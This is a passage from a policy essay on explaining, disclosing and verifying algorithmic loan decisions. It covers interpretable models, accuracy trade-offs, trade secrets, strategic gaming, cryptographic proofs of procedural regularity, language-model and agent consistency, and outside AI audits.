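With an interpretable model, the lender does not need a second program to estimate the reasons for a decision. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that an explanation taken directly from the model is faithful by design, whereas a post-hoc explanation may misrepresent the decision's causes. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism of post-hoc explanations would not apply to interpretable models, though they want more research. Whether interpretable models are less accurate is a separate dispute.

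The loan example supports them, with one reservation. The calculation 600 − 80 + 20 − 40 = 500 involves no reference group, so the lender doesn't have to choose one unless it shortens the calculation to a "main reason". A lender with an interpretable model should therefore send the whole calculation, at least when it is short enough to read.

Other researchers hope to make neural networks themselves readable. A network's neurons, the small units that do its calculations, often respond to several unrelated concepts, though some respond to only one. Anthropic and others have therefore trained a second program, called a sparse autoencoder, to split a network's activity into a larger number of features, many of which match a single recognisable concept.

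If such methods improve, an auditor might be able to trace a decision through a network instead of estimating its causes from outside. That would weaken the claim that complex models have no discoverable reasons. But a decision may involve a great many features, so knowing what each one stands for is still far from giving an applicant a reason they can use.

A perfect explanation of a model can still be a poor guide to the person it assesses. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes an employer whose system predicts how long people will stay in a job. Suppose the employer treats a low forecast as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence. Even if the forecast is accurate and everyone can see how it was calculated, neither fact supports that judgement.

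Their argument also applies to the loan formula, through a standard result about missing data. Suppose that each year in the job is really worth 4 points and each €1,000 of savings 3 points, but the lender has no data on savings. If people typically have €2,000 more in savings for each extra year they have worked, the learned weight for employment will be:

4 + 3 × 2 = 10 points a year

If a scoring formula treats short employment as a sign of low savings, an applicant with two years in the job and large savings loses points for lacking money they have. "You lost 40 points for short employment" would accurately explain the formula but give a misleading picture of the applicant's finances. The applicant can point this out only if the decision letter mentions employment.

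### Which uses survive

Post-hoc explanations remain useful to developers, who can treat each one as a hypothesis and test it. If an attribution suggests that a medical model relies on a watermark in the corner of an X-ray, the developer can remove the watermark and run the model again. If the attribution turns out to be misleading, the developer has lost an afternoon's work.

People affected by a decision can rely only on the parts of an explanation that somebody can check. Applicants can compare the data the lender used with their own records. A regulator with access to the model can test a counterfactual, such as "With a debt ratio of 0.10, you would have scored 560," by running the model once, however complex it is. That statement is either true or false, even though the lender chose it from many possible counterfactuals.

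A ranked list of reasons deserves less trust, because it depends on a comparison that the reader usually can't see. Lenders could partly fix this by stating the comparison, for example "compared with the average applicant". The list could still help someone decide what to ask about next, but courts and regulators shouldn't treat it as evidence that a factor played no part.

Explanations are least dependable as a safeguard for human review. Before giving explanations to its staff, an operator should test whether reviewers catch more errors with them than with the score alone. It should not rely on reviewers' impressions, because the people in Feedzai's study often felt more confident in their decisions without making better ones.

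## What the duties cost, and whether humans are held to the same standard

Even a faithful and useful explanation can create burdens that outweigh its benefits, and so can disclosure. Four of New and Castro's eight objections concern these burdens or the fairness of imposing them: the double standard between AI and humans, lost accuracy, trade secrets and gaming.

### Loan officers are opaque too

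A loan officer who refuses an application can give a reason, but it may not be the real one. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that people often mistake their own motives and invent justifications afterwards. It cites research suggesting that prejudicial publicity influences judges about as much as jurors. It also cites an experiment in which people were more willing to let a stranger jump a photocopier queue if the stranger gave a reason, even if it was only "because I have to make copies".

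Unlike New and Castro, Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation. They object to demands that a machine's inner workings be disclosed when a person would only have to name the factors that mattered most. They think the standard should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides. Their argument therefore counts more against compulsory disclosure of code than against a duty to give reasons.

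Philosophers who defend a stricter standard for machines reply that people can inspect software in a way they cannot inspect a brain. In 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, after a flight-control system that relied on a single sensor pushed the nose down. An explanation like those people give for their own actions would be that the system "believed" the nose was too high, but engineers needed to know about the single sensor to prevent another crash. A loan officer also has a claim to privacy that a scoring program lacks. If inspecting a program is easy, it makes little sense to refuse because nobody can inspect a person the same way.

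Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that machines may be as transparent as people, but argues that people are opaque in a more stable and uniform way. We know from long experience how human judgement goes wrong, while a new model may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. This is a good reason to test models more thoroughly than people, but a weaker reason to demand more explanations, because Hill also fears that a plausible explanation would hide the problem.

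Scale matters too. New and Castro acknowledge that a person assesses only a handful of loan applications a week, while a flawed algorithm could misjudge hundreds across a bank branch. When lenders share a model, its errors also fall on the same people. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse one creditworthy applicant in ten. If their errors are independent, someone who applies to all three has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongly refused by all of them. If they use the same model, the chance is 1 in 10. The total number of wrongful refusals is the same, but an applicant the model misjudges can no longer get a loan by trying another of the three lenders.

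Zerilli and colleagues doubt that scale sets machines apart, because a supreme court's rulings also bind millions of people. They add that wider impact means higher stakes, which justify a stricter standard for humans and machines alike. That is right in principle, but it supports much of what advocates of stricter rules for machines want, since a widely used scoring model affects far more people than any loan officer. Using one model for many decisions also has an advantage, because correcting the model corrects all its later decisions.

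The claim of a double standard is weakest where people already have to give reasons. Judges routinely explain their rulings, and American lenders must explain refusals whether or not they use a computer. Zerilli and colleagues object that rights of appeal are limited and that stated reasons can conceal the true ones. But an appeal court can reject even an insincere reason if it is unlawful or contradicts the evidence. An auditor can also test a model's stated reason by changing the relevant input and running the model again, which nobody can do with a judge.

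The objection that humans are not held to the same standard applies to both transparency and explainability duties. A law that also covered important human decisions would answer most of it, and could still set stricter requirements for software where inspection is easy or where one model makes decisions about a great many people.

### What interpretability costs in accuracy

New and Castro quote the data scientists Max Kuhn and Kjell Johnson, who wrote that the most powerful predictive models "are usually the least interpretable". They warn that even a small loss of accuracy could be enormously dangerous in a self-driving car.

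Of the two duties, only explainability can reduce a model's accuracy, and whether it does depends on what the law counts as an explanation. A lender can attach a post-hoc explanation to any model without losing accuracy, though the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The trade-off with accuracy arises when the law requires an interpretable model.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Rudin finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as income or age). In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The researchers gained much more by using the results to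 find and correct errors in the data.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

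The two models had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Anyone who reads the short model can see that it treats men and women differently, and can object to that.

However, the comparison shows only that a secret model had no advantage over a public one. It doesn't show whether a complex learned model would do better, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. For evidence on learned models, Rudin relies on other studies, which found standard and interpretable machine learning about equally accurate at predicting reoffending.

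Long questionnaires also create errors of their own. If staff mistype 1% of answers, the share of 130-question forms with at least one mistake is:

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 73%

CORELS makes the price of simplicity explicit. It searches for the list of rules that minimises:

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The designer chooses λ. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a fourth rule only if that rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

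In credit scoring, simpler models lose little accuracy, but probably some. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many models, gained 3 to 5 points on AUROC. This means that in 100 pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, an ensemble would rank three to five more pairs correctly.

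Newer interpretable models may close much of that gap. A generalised additive model adds up one curve for each factor, so the first two years in a job can count for more than the next ten, and a person can still read each curve separately. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven such models with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites tests in which one such model, the Explainable Boosting Machine, performed about as well as XGBoost, a popular method that is much harder to interpret.

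A broader comparison is less favourable. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, tested 16 models on 51 datasets and rated them with Elo, the system used for chess players. The Explainable Boosting Machine scored 1292 and the top model 1569. The gap of 277 points gives the top model an expected win rate of:

1 / (1 + 10^(−277/400)) = 83%

However, Elo measures how often a model wins, not by how much. A lender would care about an 83% win rate if the model typically won by five percentage points, but hardly at all if it typically won by a tenth of a point.

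The newest opaque models may widen the gap in credit. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Models already trained on large collections of tables, many of them artificial, performed best on average. One of these, TabPFN-3, beat CatBoost, a strong conventional method, on 13 of the 14 datasets. The gains were largest when the data contained few past loans or very few defaults.

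*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For sorting cases into two classes, such as repaid or defaulted, no method was consistently best. A lender that finds one interpretable model inaccurate has therefore not shown that it must trade accuracy for interpretability. A law that prescribed one type of model would also serve some lenders badly.

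The trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is real for images and language. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models lose accuracy when the answer depends on many factors in combination. A single pixel carries almost no information about whether a photograph shows a dog. A model that adds up a score for each word will misread "not bad", because both words look negative on their own. Baesens and colleagues describe neural networks as the uncontested leaders in both fields. Rudin accepts that they perform much better on images, but thinks developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

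New and Castro's self-driving car thus illustrates the trade-off well but is a poor guide to lending or sentencing. Rudin proposes two rules that would reflect this difference. The first would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The second, milder rule would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

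The milder rule is the better starting point, because it would replace a general argument about accuracy with a figure for each use. Regulators would still have to decide how large a gap in accuracy justifies using an opaque model. If an interpretable model made one more mistake per 100 applications, a bank with 100,000 applicants would make 1,000 more wrong decisions, some of them refusals of people who would have repaid.

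### Trade secrets

In *Whither Algorithmic Accountability?*, a commentary for another American think tank, the Niskanen Center, Stapp (2018) shares New and Castro's worry about trade secrets. How much a company loses depends on what it has to disclose and to whom.

| What the law requires | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|
| Publishing the model | Everything, permanently |
| Confidential review by a regulator or court | Nothing, unless someone leaks it |
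| The full calculation for each applicant | A simple formula from one letter, a complex model only from many |
| The main reasons for each decision | Some of the factors that count, but not their weights |

The imaginary lender's formula shows how much an individual explanation can reveal. Suppose a letter says that the applicant lost 80 points for a debt ratio of 0.40, gained 20 for two years in the job, lost 40 for one missed payment and scored 500. A competitor who guesses that the formula is linear can divide each figure to get the weights of 200, 10 and 40. The starting figure is then:

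500 + 80 − 20 + 40 = 600

For a simple model, sending each applicant the whole calculation amounts to publishing the model. The same is true of a linear model with 500 variables if the letter lists every weight. Someone who saw only the scores would need 501 suitably varied applications to work out the weights and the starting figure.

Neural networks are harder to copy, but researchers have built close imitations from large numbers of a model's answers. They have also shown that explanations can greatly reduce the number of answers needed, especially when the explanations show how the output responds to each input. The risk is greatest when a service explains an unlimited number of invented cases to anyone who asks. A lender that explains only real decisions to the people concerned reveals much less, although applicants could still pool the explanations they receive.

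Disclosure can hurt a company without hurting the public. Rudin points out that there is no obvious way to make money from a three-rule model that anyone can copy. If courts pay for COMPAS partly because they do not know that a three-rule model performs as well, disclosure would cost the seller its profits but save the public money. The public loses only if the profits protected by secrecy fund models that are actually better. For those, Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model. This could work for a court system that buys a model, but not for a bank that built one for its own use.

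Secrecy can also harm users. Rudin recounts that during California's 2018 wildfires, Google showed air quality ratings from a company called BreezoMeter. The company rated the air as good when it was dangerous according to other models, and outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong.

*Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* notes that publishing training data also takes away the privacy of the people in the records. Paying the developer does not make up for that loss.

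Trade secrecy is therefore a strong objection to general publication and very detailed explanations, but a weak one to giving people the main reasons or to the kind of confidential review that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* allows.

### Gaming, and the mistake about PageRank

New and Castro's main example of gaming is Google's early search engine. They write that its PageRank algorithm ordered results by factors such as a site's keywords and meta tags (labels in a page's code hidden from visitors), so site owners could cheat by adding hidden text. Stapp thinks this example refutes the idea that disclosure would do companies little harm.

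But PageRank does not score keywords or meta tags. It scores the links between pages, using a formula that Google's founders published in 1998:

page's score = 0.15 / number of pages + 0.85 × sum of (linking page's score / number of links on that page)

The sum covers every page that links to the one being scored. A link from a page with a score of 0.06 and three outgoing links adds 0.85 × 0.06 / 3 = 0.017. People could use hidden keywords to manipulate the word-matching parts of a search engine, including Google's, but they needed links to raise a page's PageRank.

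The correction makes the example much less favourable to secrecy. Google built a successful business on a formula that its rivals and every website owner could read. The formula was harder to game than keyword matching because a link from a popular page is harder to get than a hidden word is to add. People still gamed it by buying links and setting up networks of pages that linked to one another. Secrecy has not stopped gaming either. No law requires disclosure, yet Stapp values the search optimisation industry at $65 billion, although some of its work makes websites better.

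People can respond to a published rule by improving, by deceiving, or by changing their score without doing either. Loan applicants who know that debt counts against them might pay off a loan, which makes them safer borrowers, or they might hide it. They might also borrow from a relative for a month to clear the debt before applying, which raises their score without a lie but leaves them no better able to repay.

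Rudin argues that a system people can game was probably badly designed, and that raising a credit score ought to mean becoming more creditworthy. This is a good aim, but learned models often don't work that way. The model that used employment partly as a stand-in for savings gave 10 points for each year in the job, although a year by itself was worth only 4. Someone who stays two more years just to raise their score gains 20 points, but their creditworthiness improves by only 8 unless their savings grow too. Once many applicants do this, the weight of 10 is wrong, and the lender must re-estimate it.

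Computer scientists call the study of such responses strategic classification. They model decision-making as a game in which the decision-maker chooses a rule and people then spend effort or money adapting to it. They have found that keeping the rule secret can hurt the decision-maker.

Suppose the lender wants to approve people whose real score is at least 560, and knows that anyone can gain 20 points by borrowing from a relative. It can publish a cut-off of 580, which only applicants with a real score of at least 560 can reach. If the lender keeps the rule secret, an applicant with a real score of 565 may not know that they need to borrow from a relative, and the lender turns away a good customer. If it lowers the cut-off to 560 to avoid this, well-advised applicants with real scores of 540 to 559 also get loans.

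The published rule is still unfair to people without a relative who can lend them money. A better solution is for the formula to use each applicant's average debt over the past year, so that a one-month loan would make little difference.

Secrecy also discourages real improvement. An applicant who scores 540 could reach 560 by permanently reducing their debt ratio by 0.10. If nobody tells them, they stay in debt and the lender loses a customer it wanted.

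Both duties make it easier for people to game decisions, and how much easier depends mostly on which factor is disclosed. A lender can safely reveal factors that it verifies independently, such as employment checked against tax records, and factors that people can change only by becoming better borrowers.

Disclosing a fraud-detection rule can help thieves evade it. If a bank revealed that it reviews transfers above €5,000, thieves would send €4,900. The bank could keep the threshold secret and still publish how often it blocks honest customers. It could also tell a customer which payment it stopped and how to prove that the payment was genuine.

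## Whether verification can replace disclosure and explanation

Confidence measures and procedural regularity avoid most of the drawbacks of disclosure and explanation. A lender can report how often its predictions come true, and prove that it applied one rule to everyone, without showing competitors its formula, teaching applicants to game it or giving up an opaque model. If these two forms of verification also revealed every problem that disclosure and explanation reveal, legislators would have little reason to impose the more burdensome duties. One way to test whether they do is to imagine four faults in the lender's system and ask who would notice each.

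### Four faults in one loan system

Suppose staff override the rule by refusing some applicants who scored above 560 and approving friends who scored below it. Confidence figures won't reveal this, because they describe the system's predictions, not what staff did afterwards. A refused applicant can recompute the score or ask for a proof, but the friends have no reason to complain.

Suppose staff follow the rule, but the rule takes 50 points off applicants from certain postcodes. If 80% of applicants from an ethnic minority live there and only 10% of other applicants do, minority applicants lose 40 points on average and the others lose 5. The lender can still prove that it applied the same rule to everyone and that the rule doesn't use ethnicity.

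A calibration check may not expose the deduction either. Suppose 100 applicants come from one of these postcodes. Half have steady wages, and 90% of them would repay, compared with 50% of the rest. A lender that ignores wages could estimate a 70% chance of repayment for all 100, which is correct on average. If it lends only to people with at least an 80% chance, it refuses everyone in the postcode, including the 50 steady earners who would have qualified if it had considered wages.

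Suppose instead that the system overstates the risk of lending to one group, giving certain young applicants a 70% chance of repaying when 85% would. The formula, the letters and the proofs can all describe the calculation accurately without revealing that the prediction is wrong. To find the error, someone has to compare predictions with repayments for that group. If the lender has been refusing these applicants, it must first lend to a random sample of them. If 170 out of 200 repaid, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 80% to 90%, well above the system's 70%.

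Finally, suppose the rule deducts 30 points for applications sent after midnight, but the lender gives debt as the reason in its letters. The scores still come from the committed rule and the predictions may still be calibrated, but the explanation the law required is false.

| Fault | Published formula | Letter of reasons | Confidence figures | Proof that one rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
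| Staff override the rule | A refused applicant can find it by recomputing the score | Rarely helps, since staff can invent a reason | No | A refused applicant can find it. An auditor can find favours by comparing loans with proofs |
| Postcode stands in for ethnicity | Anyone can see that postcode counts, but needs population data to see whom it hurts | An applicant may learn that postcode counted | Not if the figures match repayments | No |
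| Risk overstated for one group | No | No | The lender or an auditor can find it with repayment data for each group | No |
| Letters give false reasons | An applicant can find it if the formula is short enough to follow | No | No | An applicant can find it only if the proof also covers the reasons |

No tool reveals all four faults. Confidence figures and proofs together reveal the overrides and the overstated risk, but not the postcode deduction or the false letters. A published formula works better if the system is a simple rule, but if the system is a neural network, an applicant could not use the formula to check a letter.

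### What verification can take over

Kroll and colleagues propose a way for a lender to prove that its secret rule passes a test, and such proofs can replace some disclosure. If the lender knew applicants' ethnicity, it could run the committed rule on last year's applications and prove that the rule approved, say, 35% of minority applicants and 60% of the others. The public would learn the effect of the postcode deduction without seeing the formula.

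This is a good reason not to insist on publishing formulas. But publishing approval rates, which are test results, is still a form of transparency. The lender would be replacing one disclosure with another that is more useful and easier to trust. The proof also wouldn't give a refused applicant anything to correct or contest, so the applicant would still need an explanation.

Disclosure depends on verification too. An auditor could find all four faults without cryptography if the lender handed over the formula, the letters, the loan book and repayment records for each group. But the auditor would have to know that these documents describe the system the lender really uses. Kroll and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests. A lender could similarly show its auditor a formula with no postcode deduction. If the lender had earlier made a commitment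 to the real formula, that would expose the switch.

### Who has to be convinced

Even a reliable check protects people only if someone with a reason to act sees the result. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) that any accountability scheme must specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. They draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as an enforceable duty to explain and justify one's conduct to a "forum". The forum can ask questions, pass judgement and sometimes impose sanctions. It might be a regulator, a court, a journalist or the people harmed.

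In New and Castro's scheme, the operator first checks whether the system works "in accordance with the operator's intentions". A lender that added the postcode deduction to keep out an ethnic minority would pass this check, because the system does what the lender intended.

New and Castro describe a case in Indiana, where the state automated its decisions on who could receive welfare and wrongful refusals rose dramatically. The writer Virginia Eubanks concluded that officials had designed the system to cut welfare spending covertly, without changing policy. If she was right, the system worked as its operator intended, and checking it against those intentions would not have revealed a problem.

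New and Castro have a partial answer, because the operator must also be able to correct harmful outcomes, and discrimination is illegal whether or not a computer carries it out. But they say that if the operator's controls were thorough, a regulator could likely conclude that the operator was neither negligent nor intending harm. Thorough controls are good evidence that an operator wasn't negligent, but they are weak evidence that it meant well, since a lender that wanted to exclude a minority would also want its system to work reliably.

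Kroll and colleagues want operators to convince people who don't trust them. Technically skilled outsiders could check the proofs for a whole system, and other people could use a simple program to check their own results. Outsiders can look for patterns across many cases, such as a lender refusing minority applicants more often, which an applicant can't see from one letter. But outsiders may not know that one applicant's file contains a stranger's missed payment. The applicant does know, so a right to an explanation adds something that outside verification lacks.

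These people need different evidence, so a proof that satisfies one of them can't replace the evidence the others need. The operator's own checks are still useful because they can catch mistakes before they harm anyone, but they can't settle a dispute about what the operator was trying to do.

### A design that combines the tools

The lender could cover most of the gaps by committing to its rule in advance, proving that each applicant's reasons came from that rule, reporting calibration and approval rates for each group, and giving an independent auditor full access.

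Proving the reasons is simple for the one-line formula, because the letter can include the calculation. For complex models, *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) attaches a zero-knowledge proof to an explanation from LIME. LIME generates cases similar to the applicant's and fits a simple formula to the model's decisions on them. The factors with the largest weights in that formula are the reasons.

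A dishonest lender could run LIME on a different model from the one that made the decision, or keep drawing new sets of similar cases until it got harmless reasons. ExpProof prevents the first with a commitment to the model. It prevents the second by generating the cases from a combined random number, much as in the visa lottery, with the applicant supplying one part.

The lender must also prove that it fitted the simple formula correctly. Repeating the whole fitting process inside a proof would be slow, so ExpProof checks the answer instead:

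excess error ≤ error of the lender's answer − lowest error that any answer could have

A companion calculation gives a guaranteed lower limit for the last term. If the lender's answer has an error of 10.3 and no answer can have an error below 10.2, the lender's error is within 0.1 of the lowest possible. The applicant's software can confirm this without access to the model's weights.

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three datasets, including the German loan records. With 300 invented cases per explanation, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. That is fast enough for a loan decision, but the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, and converting them to the number format the proofs require lowered their accuracy by about 1%.

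LIME is less informative for applicants far from the cut-off. If the lender would refuse everyone similar to them, the invented cases reveal little about what would lead to approval. Yadav and colleagues therefore also tested a version that moves away from the applicant's data in several directions until the decision changes, then explains the nearest case it finds with the opposite decision. Proofs for this version took almost five minutes, compared with just over one minute for the ordinary version.

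ExpProof would expose a lender that used one model to decide and another to explain, but not one that had trained a single model to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking LIME explanations. Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this would require a proof of how the lender trained the model. They also treat the faithfulness of explanations as a separate requirement. A valid proof shows that the lender ran LIME correctly, but the explanation may still be a poor guide to what the applicant should change.

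The auditor looks for what the proofs miss, and needs full access because testing a program from outside is the weakest way to examine it. Kroll and colleagues cite a study in which changing a user's gender changed whether the user saw advertisements for high-paying jobs. The researchers could not identify the cause or tell whether the result would hold beyond their own data. An auditor with the lender's code and records could investigate both the cause of such a result and how widely it holds.

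Even an auditor with full access to a lender's program can miss hidden instructions that take effect only for one special input. Testing 10,000 ordinary applications might not trigger them. According to Kroll and colleagues, a hidden entry point of this kind survived for years in Juniper's security devices despite expert review. An auditor looking for favouritism should therefore examine the loans the lender made as well as the program.

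The auditor would also have to ask whether the evidence justifies the rule. Mukundan and colleagues propose that an institution write a "Validity Case" for each claim it makes about people, setting out the evidence and the limits of its use for an independent reviewer. If the evidence falls short, the institution might have to narrow the claim, collect more data or reconsider past decisions. A lender that deducts points for a postcode would have to say what it thinks the postcode shows. Repayment records might support the claim that people from there have repaid less often, but not that they are unreliable. The reviewer could also ask why the lender hadn't used wages instead.

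### The Niskanen Center's scheme

Such a design would be excessive for many systems. Stapp's commentary for the Niskanen Center suggests choosing the tool according to the importance of the decision and the complexity of the algorithm:

| | Simple algorithm | Complex algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Unimportant decision | No new rules | No new rules |
| Important decision | Some explanation | Confidence measures, proof of procedural regularity or error analysis |

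Stapp calls the scheme a work in progress. Its advantages are that it spares trivial uses, such as film recommendations, and allows for complex models being harder to explain. But it wrongly treats the tools as substitutes for one another, as the four faults show.

If the lender uses its simple formula, the scheme may require only an explanation. The overstated risk would then go undiscovered, and nobody would check whether the letters were true. If the lender uses a neural network, it might have to provide only one of the three tools in the last box. A proof of procedural regularity alone would not reveal the postcode deduction or the overstated risk. Error analysis could reveal both if the lender examined the right groups, but the applicant might still get no reasons for the decision.

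The lender also chooses how complex its model is, so under this scheme it could avoid explaining refusals by replacing a readable formula with an opaque model, even if the new model was hardly more accurate. The table drops the explanation for opaque models, when the applicant is least able to work out the reasons alone. Stapp's own text suggests a better rule. Stapp writes that highly consequential decisions call for "maximal explainability and procedural regularity".

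Importance is a sounder basis for the duties, though it is not always obvious. Refusing CK a €10-a-month phone contract might look minor to the phone company. Not showing someone one job advertisement is minor, but an algorithm that hides thousands of good jobs from the same group can do serious harm. Regulators should therefore judge importance by the combined effect of a system's decisions. Complexity should affect only how the operator meets its duties. A lender with a short formula can send the calculation, while one with a neural network may need to provide a tested counterfactual and a proof.

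### When outputs and versions change

Procedural regularity is easy to define for a formula that always gives the same answer to the same input. It is harder to define for a general-purpose language model, because random sampling can lead the model to approve an application on one run and refuse it on the next.

This gives staff a new way to do favours. Suppose a model refuses a borderline application 80% of the time. An employee who runs it ten times has a good chance of getting at least one approval:

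1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

Every run uses the same model and instructions, so a proof of the successful run would be valid even if an employee had rerun the application until it succeeded. The lender could prevent this by using a seed that staff can't control, as in the visa lottery, and allowing only one official run per application. It would also have to standardize the wording of the request so that employees couldn't rephrase it to get a different answer.

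A fixed seed prevents manipulation, but the applicant's loan would still depend on luck. Randomness is fair when people with equal claims compete for scarce places, as in a visa lottery. A lender has no such reason to refuse one of two identical applicants. The lender could instead run the model 25 times and take the majority decision, which for this application would almost always be a refusal.

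AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, raise a further problem because they can choose what to look up. A lender's agent might check one applicant's employer and search for another applicant's name online. The lender could truthfully say that it used the same model, instructions and tools for both, even though the second applicant faced an investigation that the first did not.

Kroll and colleagues say that others can reproduce a system's decisions only if the system records everything it receives from its surroundings. An agent would have to save each web page and database entry as it was at the time. An auditor could then replay the case, but this would show only how the agent reached one decision, not whether it would have investigated someone else in the same way.

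The lender could deal with this by keeping the evidence constant, as well as the model. It might require the agent to consult the same three records for every applicant and block all other searches. This gives up some of the flexibility that makes agents useful, but that is probably worthwhile for a loan decision. An operator that needs the flexibility can test for equal treatment statistically, although this would only estimate consistency, not prove it. It could submit hundreds of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, run each several times and compare the approval rates.

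A model update in April can also mean that applicants in March and May face different procedures, perhaps without the lender knowing. The lender can commit to each version and record the dates when it was in use, if the developer lets it keep a version fixed. Before switching, it should run past applications through both versions and compare individual decisions, because these can change even when the overall approval rate doesn't. For example, both versions might approve 60 of every 100 applicants, but the new one might refuse four whom the old one would have approved and approve four whom it would have refused.

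"The same procedure" can therefore mean only that everyone judged under one version gets the same procedure. Kroll and colleagues suggest expiry dates for government software so that officials have to review it periodically. An expiry date on each committed version would similarly make the lender decide when its rule changes, and would let applicants know which rule it used.

### The move to outside audits

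Lawmakers and companies have begun to use outside auditors, so far mainly to check developers of the most advanced models. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires annual independent audits starting a year later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York have similar safety laws, but neither requires these audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

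The Illinois act's audit duty applies to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act. The act also requires developers to disclose their safety practices publicly, so Illinois uses audits to check disclosures rather than replace them.

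In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary commitments at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, but control standards are due in January. The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled what they should check. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

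Neither scheme would help the refused loan applicant, because both cover the safety of a developer's models, not an operator's decisions about individuals. They also share weaknesses that would matter if legislators extended audits to lending.

Illinois requires a compliance audit, which in the ordinary sense checks whether a company did what the law and its own documents say. This resembles procedural regularity. Unless the auditor may also judge the safety plan itself, a company could write an undemanding plan, follow it perfectly and pass.

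Another problem with verification is that the company hires the auditor, who may want the contract again next year. A related problem arose under New York's hiring law, when some employers paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A regulator could avoid both problems by appointing the auditor, charging the company and publishing the findings. Courts already do something similar when they appoint technical experts, known as special masters.

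Auditors can also be wrong. Kroll and colleagues compare their tools with DNA evidence, which American courts took years to accept in the 1980s and 1990s. Some people still worry that courts trust certain DNA methods too readily. Kroll and colleagues suggest letting several experts test the same system, so that each can challenge the others' findings. In a discrimination case, this would mean giving the applicant's expert the same access as the lender's.

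Cooper and colleagues warn that professional standards, including audits, do not by themselves guarantee accountability. Someone must be able to act on the findings. The Illinois Attorney General can seek penalties, but a voluntary commitment gives no one comparable power.

Auditors will sometimes find harm without finding a violation. New and Castro suggest a model from American aviation, where investigators publish safety recommendations after a crash even if nobody broke a rule. An auditor might find that the postcode deduction was lawful but that wages predicted repayment better. If the auditor published a recommendation, the lender would know what to change, and the next auditor could check whether it had done so.
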